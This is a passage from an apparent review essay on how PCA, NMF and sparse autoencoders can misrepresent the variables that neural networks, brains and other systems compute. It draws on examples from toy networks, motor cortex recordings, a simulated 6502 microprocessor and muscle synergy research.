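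They found the same kind of gap in larger transformers that predict the next character of computer code. The models were trained on Java, and simplifying their attention heads changed their predictions more on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was largest for a head that helps copy names used earlier in the code. When this head was reduced from 64 dimensions to 16, the model matched its original prediction for repeated words 75% of the time in Java, but as little as 61% in the other languages. There was no clear gap for Java with deeper nesting, possibly because other clues in real code help the model predict the brackets.

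These models are small, and the researchers simplified only one part at a time. They also note that fitting the directions to more varied data might shrink some of the gaps. That would help if directions were missing because the recorded data never activated them, but it would help less if the features were present with too little variance to be kept, as the two-feature experiment suggests.

### Computing with encrypted activations

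The features discussed so far have been readable along some direction. Lampinen and colleagues show that computation doesn't require this. Their example is homomorphic encryption, which makes it possible to compute with encrypted numbers without decrypting them.

A toy version of homomorphic encryption cubes a number and keeps the remainder after division by 33, so 2 becomes 8 and 3 becomes 27. Multiplying these gives 216, which leaves a remainder of 18. Encrypting 6 also gives 18, because 6³ is 216. The system has therefore computed 2 × 3 = 6, but someone watching it would see only 8, 27 and 18. Fully homomorphic schemes allow addition as well as multiplication, which is enough to carry out any calculation that can be written as a circuit.

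If a network worked like this, every intermediate result would exist and every later step would depend on it, but nothing in PCA, NMF or SAEs would favour finding it. These methods use constraints on variance, signs and sparsity, and encryption is designed to hide such regularities.

Ordinary networks are very unlikely to do anything this extreme. Lampinen and colleagues note that computing with encrypted numbers is usually too slow to be practical, which suggests one reason brains and trained networks use simpler formats. A layer that begins by computing weighted sums can also easily use quantities that such sums can extract. The example proves only that a systematic computation doesn't guarantee readable activations.

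### Structure in the data that the network ignores

A more general argument against decomposing a layer's activations in isolation is that activations are a function of the inputs, so they inherit patterns from the inputs, including patterns the network never learned to use. This argument would hold even if every feature had the same variance.

Suppose a network receives two numbers, x and y, and computes x + y. In all the recorded inputs, y happens to equal x². The activations then lie on a curve, and the shortest description of each one is a single number, its position along the curve. But the network's computation doesn't depend on the curve. If we give it x = 1 and y = 0, a point off the curve, it still returns 1. Someone who has only the recordings can't tell whether the curve reflects how the network computes or just which inputs were recorded.

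Even when the network uses a curve, the method may divide it in the wrong places. In the earlier example, an SAE has 500 latents and the network uses 100 directions. Suppose 60 of those directions share the 5% of the curve where precision matters most, and the other 40 share the rest. If the SAE's latents are evenly spaced, there are about 2.4 network directions per latent in the important part and about 12 latents per network direction elsewhere, so hardly any latent matches a direction the network uses. A bigger SAE needn't help. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) finds that SAEs can slightly reduce their loss by dividing a circle among more and more latents, so stopping at the network's own number of directions wouldn't minimise the loss.

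The earlier example with colours and shapes shows the same problem for combinations, where one latent for "blue square" is sparser than separate latents for "blue" and "square". This matters more as the number of combinations grows. Suppose a network draws animals on request. Its first half sets fifty variables, such as furriness and tail length, and its second half draws whatever they describe. An SAE trained on the second half might find latents for "giraffe" and "elephant", because only one animal is present at a time. These latents would be easy to label and would predict the picture well, but the second half has no giraffe variable. Given the right fifty values, it would draw a unicorn even if the data contained no unicorns, and you could not tell this from a dictionary of known animals.

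However, an SAE trained on a language model has to cover many different tasks. If it has 16,000 latents for 100 tasks, it has an average of 160 per task, enough for fifty animal variables but not for a thousand individual animals. The limited size of the dictionary may therefore push the SAE back towards the variables the network uses. This is a good reason not to generalise from single-task examples, although nobody knows how the two pressures balance in a real model.

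### Ten neurons that compute x²

The clearest example is a layer that computes a single function. Let x be anywhere between −5 and 5, with all values equally likely. Five neurons respond to positive x, with activations ReLU(x), ReLU(x − 1), and so on up to ReLU(x − 4). Five more do the same for −x. The next layer computes

ReLU(x) + 2[ReLU(x − 1) + … + ReLU(x − 4)] + the same sum for −x

At x = 3, the first five activations are 3, 2, 1, 0 and 0, so the result is 3 + 2(2 + 1) = 9. At x = 2.5, the result is 6.5, while the true square is 6.25. The error is never more than 0.25, so this is a decent approximation to x². Each neuron has a weight of 1 or 2, and the weights define one direction in the ten-dimensional space of activations. Changing the activations along any of the nine perpendicular directions doesn't affect the output.

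PCA on these activations gives the following.

| Direction | Share of total variance | Correlation with the output | Change in the output after a push of length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First PCA component | 72% | 0 | 0 |
| Second PCA component | 25% | 0.99 | 4.7 |
| Direction the next layer reads | 16% | 1 | 5.8 |

The first component has the same sign as x. It describes the layer well, because the layer does contain the sign of x. But the network's output is the same for 3 and −3, and pushing the activations along this component doesn't change it. An SAE would do something similar. Two latents, one for positive x and one for negative x, could explain about 96% of the variance with only one active at a time. Neither would represent x², since each is off for half of the inputs.

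PCA partly succeeds with the second component. Its values follow x² almost perfectly, so a researcher who plotted them against the output would probably identify the component correctly. But its direction is about 37 degrees away from the one the next layer reads. The activations alone also don't show that this component is more important than the first.

In this case, we can see what the network uses by looking at the next layer's weights. Real layers are harder because they may compute many functions at once. If each input needs only a few functions, a layer of 40,000 neurons might compute 80,000 functions, each using ten neurons that it shares with others. Each function then has a ten-dimensional space in which perhaps one direction matters, and these spaces overlap. A decomposition might return several directions from each space. All of them would be active on inputs related to the same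 function, so they could get sensible labels even if later layers used none of them.

### Replies to the argument

One reply is that activations are still a good place to start. Training favours regularities that help with the task, so much of the structure in a network's activations should be structure it has learned to use. Researchers also need data to interpret a network's variables. Someone could know every weight of a classifier that separates A from B and still not know whether it is safe without knowing what A and B are. Lampinen and colleagues agree that analysing activations is useful, since the high-variance features they found do affect the network's answers. They think the bias mainly limits how complete the analysis can be.

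This is a good reason to study activations, but it gives less support for studying them alone. A method can use real data and still account for what later layers do with the activations, as end-to-end training does. A network with limited capacity also can't use every regularity in its data, so some of what a decomposition finds will be structure in the data that the network doesn't use.

Using interventions to discard components that have no effect can't improve the components that remain after a decomposition. In the x² layer, this would remove the first component, but the best remaining component for x² would still point 37 degrees away from the direction the next layer reads. In the example with a and b, researchers would keep both PCA components because both affect the output, yet neither is the variable a + b.

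Interventions also can't recover what the decomposition missed. Lampinen and colleagues point out that researchers usually choose what to intervene on with the same variance-driven tools, so they may confirm one mechanism after another without noticing that they have tested only high-variance ones. A strong intervention on one mechanism can also mask a weaker one that normally contributes, making the first look like the whole explanation. They recommend characterising a system's behaviour as completely as possible, under many different conditions. In the two-feature network this would quickly reveal the problem, because the high-variance components can't account for the hard answers. It's much more difficult for a language model or a brain, because no one has a full list of the answers to account for.

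One reply is that a description can be useful even if it is at a different level from the network's own. If an SAE finds "red square" and "red circle" where the network uses "red", the effects of those two latents should add up to the effect of "red". A researcher would still have learned that the model represents red things and squares. On this view, the network doesn't use human concepts, so every description translates the computation into human terms, and people may want to analyse the same computation at several levels.

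Proponents of the argument answer that the same defence would justify reading the raw neurons. The neurons describe the activations perfectly, whereas an SAE always leaves some error. Every direction the network uses is a weighted sum of neurons, so in that sense the neurons also contain the right features, just divided up differently. A researcher who correctly accounted for the later layers could work out the network's variables from the neurons too. But the purpose of a decomposition is to find those variables, so a method that leaves this step to the researcher has failed.

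This answer is right about the network's variables, but it doesn't fully address the reply. A good set of latents would be much easier for people to interpret than a language model's neurons, and knowing which concepts a model represents is valuable in itself. For example, a latent for "red square" is adequate for a monitor that only has to raise an alarm when a red square appears. It's less useful for predicting what the network will do with a combination missing from the recordings. If the recordings contained no green circles, a dictionary of combinations would have no latent for them, but a network with separate directions for colour and shape could still handle a green circle easily. How much the wrong variables matter therefore depends largely on whether anyone wants to use the decomposition beyond the data it came from.

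## When does PCA show patterns that the system does not contain?

In the x² layer, the first principal component was a direction that the layer contained but the network did not use. When applied to activity recorded over time, PCA can also produce wave-shaped components even when nothing in the system oscillates.

### Phantom oscillations

Suppose we record a thousand neurons, and each follows its own random walk, going up or down by a random amount at every step. The neurons share no signal and none of them oscillates. Yet the value of the first principal component traces half a cycle of a cosine over the recording, the second traces a full cycle, and the third traces one and a half. In a long recording of many neurons, the first component explains about 61% of the variance, the second about 15%, and the first ten together about 94%. Plotting the second component against the first gives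 a parabola, because cos 2x = 2cos²x − 1. A researcher could easily mistake this curve for a path that the population follows.

*Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (Shinn, 2023) calls such waves phantom oscillations. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023), a commentary on Shinn's paper, explains that phantom oscillations arise when signals are smooth in time or space, or when the data contain shifted copies of a signal. Most brain recordings have at least one of these properties.

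To see why, treat each neuron's trace as one observation, with one entry for each time point. The covariance matrix then has a row and a column for every time point. Suppose the covariance between two times depends only on the gap k between them, and call it c(k). Multiplying this matrix by the wave cos(ωt) gives

Σ c(k) cos(ω(t + k)) = [Σ c(k) cos(ωk)] cos(ωt)

where the sums run over all gaps, positive and negative. The sine terms for k and −k cancel because c(k) = c(−k). The result is the same wave multiplied by a number, so the wave is an eigenvector and the number in square brackets is its variance. This holds exactly if the time points form a loop, and approximately for a long recording with a beginning and an end.

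The derivation requires that the covariance between two time points depends only on how far apart they are, so it also applies to systems that do not oscillate. Smoothness then determines the order of the components. For example, if 12 time points form a loop, and each has a variance of 1, a covariance of 0.5 with its two neighbours and 0 with the rest, a wave of frequency ω has a variance of 1 + cos ω, so slower waves come first.

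| Cycles around the loop | Variance of each component | Number of components |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (constant) | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.87 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.13 | 2 |
| 6 (alternating signs) | 0 | 1 |

The first principal components are low-frequency waves because neighbouring points tend to have similar values. Most frequencies have two components, a sine and a cosine, and plotting one against the other gives a circle.

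Shifts have the same effect without any noise. Konstantin (2012) made a signal of 250 values from 50 random levels, each lasting five steps. He made 1,000 copies, shifted each by a random amount, and applied PCA. The components were sine waves at the signal's strongest frequencies. They don't show how the waves lined up to produce the signal's shape, so playing the signal backwards would have given the same components.

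The argument also applies to space. Park (2024), in *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems*, shows that when a physical system on a grid behaves the same way at every position, the components correspond to waves across the grid, and each component's variance corresponds to the wave's strength. Dyer and Kording note that PCA on photographs likewise gives Fourier components, which are waves that extend across the whole image. Sparse coding instead finds small local patches in the same kind of data.

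PCA's description of the data is still correct, since any signal can be written as a sum of waves, and slow waves are the most efficient choice for smooth data. But very different systems can have the same components. Dyer and Kording show three data sets with the same principal components: a bell-shaped cloud, a set of separate clusters, and a line drawing of a dinosaur.

Shinn warns that ordinary cross-validation doesn't detect phantom oscillations. If we divide a recording into two halves, both are equally smooth, so PCA finds the same waves in each, even though the system doesn't contain them.

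A better check is to compare the recording with artificial data that are just as smooth but don't oscillate. The climate researchers Allen and Smith developed an early version of this test in *Monte Carlo SSA* to detect irregular oscillations in coloured noise, where values close together in time are correlated. The researcher generates many noise series as smooth as the data and checks whether the data have more variance at a given frequency than the noise usually does. The random walks would fail this test if the noise series were also random walks. The test depends on a good model of the noise, and independent noise at each time point would be a poor one because it isn't smooth.

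### One signal that appears as two

Slight differences in timing can also make a single signal look like several. Kobak, Brendel and colleagues (2014), in *Demixed principal component analysis of population activity in higher cortical areas*, found a likely case in recordings of 832 neurons from the prefrontal cortex of two monkeys. The monkeys felt two vibrations three seconds apart and reported which had the higher frequency. Demixed PCA looks for components that each depend on one aspect of the task, such as the first vibration or the monkey's decision. The several components it found for the decision resembled one another's derivatives, as expected if they came from one signal with slight differences in timing.

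The later version of the paper, *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data*, shows how this can happen. Suppose every neuron responds to the same signal z(t), but neuron i has its own strength aᵢ and a small time shift τᵢ:

yᵢ(t) = aᵢz(t + τᵢ)

If the shift is small, the signal at the shifted time is roughly its present value plus its rate of change multiplied by the shift. This gives

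yᵢ(t) ≈ aᵢz(t) + aᵢτᵢz′(t)

For the whole population, we can write this as

y(t) ≈ a z(t) + b z′(t)

where a is the list of strengths and b is the list of products aᵢτᵢ. With no shifts, the activity lies along the single direction a. With shifts, it also varies along b. If a and b are perpendicular and the signal returns to its starting value, the covariance matrix is approximately

C ≈ aaᵀ⟨z²⟩ + bbᵀ⟨z′²⟩

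where the angle brackets mean an average over time. PCA therefore returns two components, one shaped like z and the other like its derivative. Keeping more terms of the expansion gives further components that resemble higher derivatives.

Two neurons are enough to show this. If one responds 20 milliseconds early and the other 20 milliseconds late, with equal strength, PCA gives their sum, which follows z, and their difference, which follows z′.

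The extra component can be fairly large. Suppose many neurons respond with equal strength to a bell-shaped signal with a standard deviation of 100 milliseconds, and their time shifts have a standard deviation of 50 milliseconds. The second component then accounts for about a tenth of the variance, which is more than many researchers would dismiss as noise.

The shifts in the monkey recordings probably arose because the researchers recorded most neurons in different sessions and pooled them afterwards. A monkey's responses don't begin at exactly the same time in every session, which adds a different shift to each neuron. Counting the three decision components as three separate signals would therefore be a mistake.

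Processing data before PCA can also introduce such patterns. *How does neural activity encode spontaneous motor behavior in zebrafish larvae* (2020) describes an analysis that averaged recordings before applying PCA. With a three-second window, the third and fourth components looked like sine waves. The paper attributes this "Fourier-like artifact" to small offsets between hidden signals and uses a different version of the analysis for its results.

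But if the neurons do fire at different times, the second component isn't an artefact. A later neuron could detect whether z was rising or falling by subtracting the late response from the early one. The activity would have two usable dimensions even though only one signal produced it. Whether the derivative is a computational variable would then depend on whether anything uses it, which the recordings can't show.

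### Rotations in motor cortex

Plotting the signal z on the horizontal axis and its derivative on the vertical axis gives a loop. The derivative is positive while z rises from zero and negative while z falls back, so the path moves right above the horizontal axis and returns below it, which is clockwise. Doubling the signal enlarges the loop, and reversing its sign moves the loop to the opposite side, but neither changes the direction of rotation. A population whose neurons share one signal at slightly different times can therefore appear to rotate in the same direction under every condition.

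This is relevant to one of the best-known findings about populations of neurons. In *Neural population dynamics during reaching*, Churchland and colleagues (2012) recorded from the motor cortex of monkeys reaching for targets. The activity appeared to rotate in the same direction for many different reaches, although reaching isn't rhythmic. They interpreted this as a sign that the motor cortex is a dynamical system, in which the current state of the population largely determines the next. Preparing a movement would set the starting state, and the rotation would then help generate the commands to the muscles.

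Their method, jPCA, first reduces the recordings with PCA and then searches for planes in which the activity follows the rule

dx/dt = ωy,  dy/dt = −ωx

This rule describes steady rotation at a speed set by ω. jPCA fits only rules of this kind, so it always returns the plane where rotation fits best, even when the fit is poor. The evidence for rotation is therefore how closely the activity follows the rule, not the fact that jPCA found a plane.

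Lebedev and colleagues (2019) objected that jPCA finds a rotation whenever some neurons consistently respond before others, whatever caused that order. Dyer and Kording cite this work as showing that jPCA can find rotational dynamics that don't exist.

Elsayed and Cunningham had tested a related explanation in 2017, that the rotations come from smoothness and general correlations in the data. They generated random data with the same correlations across times, neurons and conditions as the real recordings, and found weaker rotations in it than in the motor cortex data. This is good evidence that smoothness and general correlations don't fully account for the rotations. It is weaker evidence against the objection about firing order, because random data can match each kind of correlation separately without preserving which neuron fires before which.

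However, neurons also peak in a fixed order in a system that really rotates, because each neuron's activity is a wave with its own delay. Showing that a sequence is enough to produce the jPCA result therefore doesn't rule out rotational dynamics in the motor cortex. It shows only that the result can't distinguish such dynamics from a sequence imposed from outside.

The rotations have held up as a description of motor cortex activity during reaching. Humphries cites work that decoded arm movements very accurately from a low-dimensional description of this area, and other work in which the patterns for different reach directions stayed the same for weeks to years. The stronger claim, that a rotating state generates the movement, needs evidence from outside the decomposition, such as perturbation experiments in animals.

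### How many dimensions does brain activity have?

If timing alone can add components, the number of components is not a simple property of the brain. Humphries uses an experiment by Stringer and colleagues to show how much the number depends on the researcher's choices. They recorded about 10,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice for an hour or more while the animals moved spontaneously, and found that 128 components accounted for about 86% of the variance that neurons reliably shared. Stringer and colleagues took this as evidence of high-dimensional activity. Humphries points out that 128 is only about 1% of the possible number, so one could equally call the activity low-dimensional.

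The length of the time bins is one reason for the ambiguity. Suppose two neurons respond to the same rare events, the second always 10 milliseconds after the first. With 5-millisecond bins, their spikes never fall into the same bin, so the neurons look unrelated and each of the two components explains half the variance. With 100-millisecond bins, their spikes share a bin about 90% of the time, so the correlation is about 0.9 and one component explains about 95% of the variance.

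Humphries found the same trend in recordings of 95 neurons from the sea slug *Aplysia*, taken at the start of the activity that drives its escape gallop. He needed fewer components to explain 80% or 90% of the variance when the bins were longer. The mouse recordings had only two frames per second, so each bin lasted 500 milliseconds, which is very long compared with a spike. On a finer time scale, the activity could have many more than 128 dimensions.

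The shape of the activity can also bias the count upward. PCA measures how many dimensions are needed to contain the activity, which may be more than the number of variables that produced it. Humphries compares this to a curved potato crisp, which has a two-dimensional surface but takes up space in three dimensions. He therefore describes the mouse result as both a lower bound, because of the long bins, and an upper bound, because PCA can't account for curvature.

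PCA can split a single variable across many components, as it does with neurons that track which way an animal is facing. Heading goes round in a loop, and Humphries cites recordings from mice in which the activity also lies on a loop. The number of components this loop needs depends on how broadly each neuron is tuned. Suppose many neurons have evenly spaced preferred headings and bell-shaped tuning curves. The covariance between two headings then depends only on the angle between them, so the components are again waves. Two components explain about 96% of the variance when the tuning width (standard deviation) is 60 degrees, but explaining 95% takes ten when the width is 15 degrees.

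Activity can also look low-dimensional because a simple task uses only a few of the dimensions that a population could reach, or because anaesthesia makes neurons fire together. When Stringer and colleagues showed mice 2,800 natural images, the responses of about 10,000 neurons in the same area didn't lie in any clearly defined smaller set of dimensions, because the importance of the components fell off gradually. Humphries suggests calling this activity medium-dimensional.

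Many of the components may also be largely unrelated to the variable under study. In the monkeys that compared vibrations, about 90% of the signal variance depended only on the time within the trial, not on the vibration or the decision. A count of components based on total variance would mainly describe this shared time course, just as explained variance in the two-feature network mainly reflected the easy feature.

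Ten components explained 94% of the random walks' variance, although a thousand independent processes produced it, so a low number of components is not evidence that the underlying system is simple. *A critical initialization for biological neural networks*, from 2026, reports that components with more variance changed more slowly in recordings from mouse cortex and hippocampus, as its model of neural networks predicts. But the components of random walks show the same pattern, so the pattern alone is weak support for the model.

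### Circles and helices in artificial networks

PCA often produces striking shapes in artificial networks too. A well-studied case is modular addition, in which a network adds two whole numbers and keeps the remainder after division by a fixed number, as on a clock. Each number has an embedding, the list of values that represents it inside the network. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) shows that after training, the first two principal components of these embeddings arrange the numbers in a circle.

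The circle alone is weak evidence about how the network adds. The task stays the same if we move every number one place round the clock, so the similarity between two embeddings may well depend only on the distance between their numbers. If it does, the principal components are waves however the network uses the embeddings.

The evidence that the network uses the circle comes from changing the activations. Kitouni and colleagues describe a method that takes points from across the plane of the first two components, converts each back into activations, and runs the rest of the network on them. The resulting map splits the plane into slices, each with its own answer. The network averages the embeddings of the two numbers and gives the answer for the slice where the average falls.

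Suppose the numbers 0 to 4 are spaced 72 degrees apart around a circle. The numbers 1 and 3 are at 72 and 216 degrees, so their average points towards 144 degrees. Averaging 2 with itself gives the same direction. Both pairs add up to 4, so one slice labelled "4" is correct for both. The numbers 0 and 4 also add up to 4, but their average points the opposite way, towards 324 degrees, so a second slice must have the same label.

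This is much stronger evidence than the picture of a circle, because it predicts the output at points that no input produces. Kitouni and colleagues add that earlier work recovered such algorithms from the network's activations and individual neurons. They also note that networks can learn different arithmetic algorithms depending on their training, so a circle in one network doesn't guarantee the same computation in another.

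Kitouni and colleagues then studied a problem where nobody knew in advance what the network would compute. They trained networks to predict properties of 3,363 atomic nuclei, mainly the binding energy (the energy needed to pull a nucleus apart), from the numbers of protons and neutrons. When they plotted the first three principal components of the embeddings of these numbers, the points formed a helix.

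A helix consists of a steady trend and two waves, so smoothness might produce this kind of shape. Kitouni and colleagues recognised this risk and gave two reasons to think their components were meaningful. The first was that the networks worked nearly as well with all but a few components set to zero. This shows that the retained directions contain most of what the network needs, but it doesn't rule out phantom oscillations, because slow waves also reproduce smooth data efficiently. If a network received the random walks as input, ten waves would preserve most of that input too.

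Their second reason is more convincing. Phantom oscillations typically have one frequency per component, with less variance at higher frequencies. But one of the leading components for proton number separated even numbers from odd ones, and alternating between even and odd is the highest frequency a sequence of whole numbers can have. This pattern had no variance at all in the loop of 12 points, so smoothness can't explain it. It also makes physical sense, because protons and neutrons tend to form pairs, so many properties of a nucleus depend on whether their numbers are even.

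Kitouni and colleagues found other signs of known physics in the layer just before the output. One component resembled the main term in a standard formula for binding energy, which grows with the size of the nucleus. Another resembled the formula's pairing term. A third had a staircase pattern that is not in the formula but resembles a correction based on "magic numbers", at which nuclei are especially stable. The researchers chose these matches from many components and many physical terms, so some resemblance was likely by chance, but chance seems a poor explanation for a pattern as unusual as the staircase.

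The evidence for the helix itself is more mixed. The helix appeared only in networks that learned to predict binding energy. Several others also placed the numbers roughly in order but had no helix, which suggests that ordered, smooth embeddings are not enough to produce one. Kitouni and colleagues also fitted a helix to the embeddings and changed its shape. Lengthening it shifted the predictions by a constant, and widening it increased their curvature, much as changing two terms in the standard formula would. So the network's output depends on these directions. However, they fitted the helix to the part of the plot that looked most like one, and other curves through the same points might have similar effects. Repeating the analysis on random embeddings with the same smoothness would show how often a helix appears by chance.

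The same question arises for language models because texts have regularities of this kind. Suppose nearby months occur in similar contexts, so that the covariance between two months' activations depends only on how many months apart they are. The table for 12 points then applies. After centring removes the constant component, the first two components arrange the months in a circle, and the components with two or three cycles add ripples. A model could have this geometry because of the statistics of its training text, without using the circle to count months.

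The circle would still be a real feature of the activations, unlike an oscillation that appears only because a researcher misaligned the data. To test whether the model computes with the circle, one could rotate a month's activation by 30 degrees in the plane of the circle and check which month the model gives as the next one. If the model uses the circle for this task, its output should shift by one month.

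## How did such components fare in a microprocessor, in muscles and in the brain?

Researchers have also tested decomposition methods outside machine learning. They know what every part of a microprocessor does, so they can check the components directly. They lack that knowledge of muscles and brains, and physiologists have argued for decades about whether the components correspond to anything the nervous system uses.

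### A microprocessor that runs Space Invaders

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard methods from neuroscience to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I computer. Other researchers had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors were connected. The resulting simulation was accurate enough to run video games, so Jonas and Kording could record every transistor while it started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

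The processor repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and then changes the numbers in its registers (small internal stores) or sends a signal out. For example, an instruction to add two numbers switches on the part of the chip that does arithmetic. A successful analysis would find parts such as the registers and the adder, and show how they work together.

Jonas and Kording ran NMF on 100,000 time steps of transistor activity, using six components because, in their judgment, that number gave the most interpretable results. They correlated each component with 25 signals whose purpose in the chip is known. One component followed the clock signal that sets the chip's pace, another followed a clock signal in the opposite phase, and a third followed the line that switches the chip between reading and writing memory.

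The chip uses all three signals and would stop working without its clock, so by most standards these matches are a success. But Jonas and Kording conclude that they give no very important insight into how the processor handles information. The clock signal would look much the same if the chip were running a spreadsheet, because it determines when each step happens but not what the step computes.

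Squared error makes such an outcome likely. Suppose 100 transistors switch with the clock, while eight others hold the bits of a number and change independently. If every transistor varies by the same amount, the clock accounts for 93% of the variance and the number for the other 7%. The matches are also less impressive than they sound. Six components and 25 signals give 150 correlations, many of the chip's signals share the clock's rhythm, and Jonas and Kording show the most interpretable results.

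Interventions on single transistors were no more informative. Jonas and Kording forced each transistor to stay on and checked whether each game still produced its first picture. They found 1,560 transistors that all three games needed, and 186 that only one game needed. The latter perform simple functions, such as adding, that aren't specific to any game, so it would be a mistake to call some of them "Donkey Kong transistors". The experiment showed which transistors mattered to each game but not what they did, which is the distinction Hu and colleagues draw between causal relevance and causal role.

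Jonas and Kording give several reasons why NMF did poorly. They recorded only the start of three games, so the data missed many of the chip's functions. NMF assumes components add linearly, but transistors interact nonlinearly. It also returns a flat list of components, whereas the chip is a hierarchy in which transistors form logic gates and gates form larger units such as adders. They think making the chip repeat a single operation would have given much clearer results.

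It's debatable how much this tells us about brains. Jonas and Kording themselves advise scepticism about generalising, because brains are analogue, slower and far more parallel, and a typical neuron has several orders of magnitude more inputs than a transistor. A difference that matters more for decomposition is that the chip stores a number in a few wires, and changing one of them changes the number. Many brain areas instead spread a quantity over large numbers of noisy neurons, so it is sensible to look for it in patterns those neurons share.

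On the other hand, the chip should be easier to analyse because it has one type of transistor and no randomness, and the recording was complete. Like the chip, the brain has modules and prominent oscillations, so Jonas and Kording see little reason to expect the same methods to be more meaningful there. The experiment can't show how often NMF fails on brains, but it does show that a component can match a signal the system really uses and still reveal very little about the computation. Neuroscientists often treat such matches as discoveries.

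### Muscle synergies

In physiology, NMF has been tested longest on muscles. To move a limb, the nervous system must control many muscles at once. According to the muscle synergy hypothesis, it simplifies this by activating muscles in groups, each with fixed proportions. Researchers look for these groups by recording the muscles' electrical activity, making it non-negative, and factorising it with NMF. Each component is a synergy, and its value at each moment is how strongly that synergy is active. One muscle can belong to several synergies. Researchers usually choose the smallest number of synergies that explains a chosen share of the variance, often 80%.

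This threshold applies only to how well the synergies fit the recordings. *Muscle synergies in neuroscience and robotics* points out that a good fit doesn't guarantee that the synergies would produce the observed movement. Suppose one muscle bends a joint with a force of 100 and another straightens it with a force of 95, leaving a net force of 5 that bends the joint. A reconstruction that sets both muscles to 97.5 reproduces 99.9% of the squared activity, but the joint doesn't move.

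In *Matrix factorization algorithms for the identification of muscle synergies* (2006), Tresch, Cheung and d'Avella simulated muscle activity from synergies they had chosen and checked whether each method recovered them. Apart from PCA, most methods performed about equally well on simulated and real data, according to Bizzi and Cheung's *The neural origin of muscle synergies* (2013). Bizzi and Cheung, who support the synergy hypothesis, conclude that the synergies are probably not an artefact of one method's assumptions.

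This is reasonable, but it shows only that the structure is in the muscle activity, not where it comes from. The first simulations also left out the limb. When researchers later built synergies into a simulated limb that had to perform a task, the methods recovered them less accurately. The task activated the synergies at the same times, so the data contained fewer of the varied combinations that factorisation needs.

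### Stimulating the spinal cord

If synergies are real units of control, we should be able to find them in the nervous system. Researchers electrically stimulated the spinal cords of frogs with no connection between brain and spinal cord, and measured the force that the leg produced. According to *Critical Points and Traveling Wave in Locomotion*, they found only a limited set of force directions, and stimulating two sites together produced intermediate directions. Bizzi and Cheung report that the force from two sites matched the sum of the separate forces in 83% of cases. They take this as evidence for spinal modules, each of which is a group of interneurons (neurons that connect other neurons) that activates a particular set of muscles.

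Electric current can also excite nerve fibres that pass through the site, so researchers repeated the experiment with NMDA, a chemical that does not. Only 24% of the sites tested responded. A minority of these produced a single steady force in one of four directions, but a rhythm was more common.

*An Optogenetic Demonstration of Motor Modularity in the Mammalian Spinal Cord* (Caggiano, Cheung and Bizzi, 2016) used light to stimulate neurons in two strains of mice. In one strain, the light activated motoneurons, which connect directly to muscles, and in the other it activated excitatory neurons more generally. Forces from two sites mostly added up in both strains. Addition therefore occurs even when the stimulation bypasses any module, which makes it weaker evidence for modules. The difference in force patterns between the strains is better evidence. When the limb was held in different positions,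 stimulating motoneurons mostly gave parallel forces, while stimulating the other neurons gave more complex and varied patterns, as one would expect if interneurons coordinated several muscles.

None of this shows that NMF finds these modules, but Bizzi and Cheung cite two results that come closer to showing it. Some neurons in the frog's spinal cord fired in time with synergies rather than individual muscles. Stimulating a monkey's motor cortex produced muscle activity that NMF decomposed into much the same synergies as it found in natural reaching and grasping.

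He, Salmas and colleagues (2025), in *State‐dependent neural representations of muscle synergies in the spinal cord*, compared synergies with single neural units. They recorded 13 units from the spinal cords of nine anaesthetised mice, along with six leg muscles, while stimulating the cord with light. For each unit, they calculated how much each muscle's activity rose around the time of the unit's spikes, and they called these six numbers the unit's muscle field. They then compared each muscle field with the three or four synergies that NMF had found in the same mouse. The similarity to the best-matching synergy averaged 0.83, where 1 would mean identical proportions.

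This number is hard to interpret without a baseline, because non-negative lists always overlap to some extent. Two lists of six random numbers between 0 and 1 have an average similarity of about 0.77. Real synergies usually concentrate on fewer muscles, so chance matches should be less similar than that. But He and colleagues mainly compared each unit's best match with its other matches, and the best match is higher by definition. Muscle activity also began to rise on average 0.4 milliseconds before the spike, so the spike can't have caused that rise. He and colleagues therefore classify the units as indirect contributors that fire together with other neurons. A muscle field thus shows which muscles are active along with a unit, not which muscles the unit drives.

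He and colleagues also changed the strength or number of the light beams. About 90% of the synergies stayed similar, but a unit's muscle field stayed similar in only 4 of 14 comparisons. The same unit could match different synergies in different conditions. They suggest that the spinal network changes how its neurons connect to muscles depending on its state. If so, synergies may still be real, but as properties of the network rather than the fixed function of particular neurons. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the study had few units and the animals were anaesthetised.

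### Synergies without a nervous system

Kutch and Valero-Cuevas (2012), in *Challenges and New Approaches to Proving the Existence of Muscle Synergies*, argue that the mechanics of a limb can produce the same components even if the nervous system controls every muscle separately. A limb has many more muscles than joints, and for small movements the muscles' changes in length depend linearly on the joint angles:

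ΔL = RΔθ

Here Δθ lists the changes in joint angle, ΔL lists the changes in muscle length, and R contains each muscle's leverage at each joint. With two joints, the muscles' length changes lie in a plane, however many muscles there are. If each muscle independently resists being stretched, its activity depends on its own length change, so muscle activity will also have few dimensions.

An example with a single joint shows how this could make NMF's components misleading. Suppose three muscles bend the joint and three straighten it, and each contracts in proportion to its own stretch. Someone else then moves the joint. Bending it stretches the three straightening muscles in fixed proportions, and straightening it stretches the other three. NMF reproduces the activity exactly with two components, one for each group. The factorisation is unique because the groups share no muscles and each is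 sometimes active alone. Yet nothing in this system activates muscles as a group. Identifiability guarantees that no other components fit the activity, but not that the system used these components to produce it.

Kutch and Valero-Cuevas used cadavers to show that muscle synergies can arise from a limb's mechanics, even if the nervous system doesn't coordinate the muscles. They attached the seven tendons of an index finger to motors, moved the fingertip around, and measured how far each tendon slid. From this they calculated how active each muscle would have been if it had simply resisted stretch. Two components explained more than 80% of the calculated activity. In a computer model of a leg with 44 muscles, five components were enough, and the components from one posture also worked in many others. Researchers had previously taken this generalisation across postures as a sign that synergies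 come from the nervous system.

The same problem can arise when a person pushes voluntarily against a fixed object. Many combinations of muscle activity produce the same force, so Kutch and Valero-Cuevas calculated all the combinations that would push in each of 16 directions. They assumed no preference among these combinations, but two components still explained over 80% of the variation in the finger's seven muscles. The ratio of components to muscles is about the same as in some published results, such as 5 synergies for 19 muscles in human reaching and 4 for 15 in cats keeping their balance.

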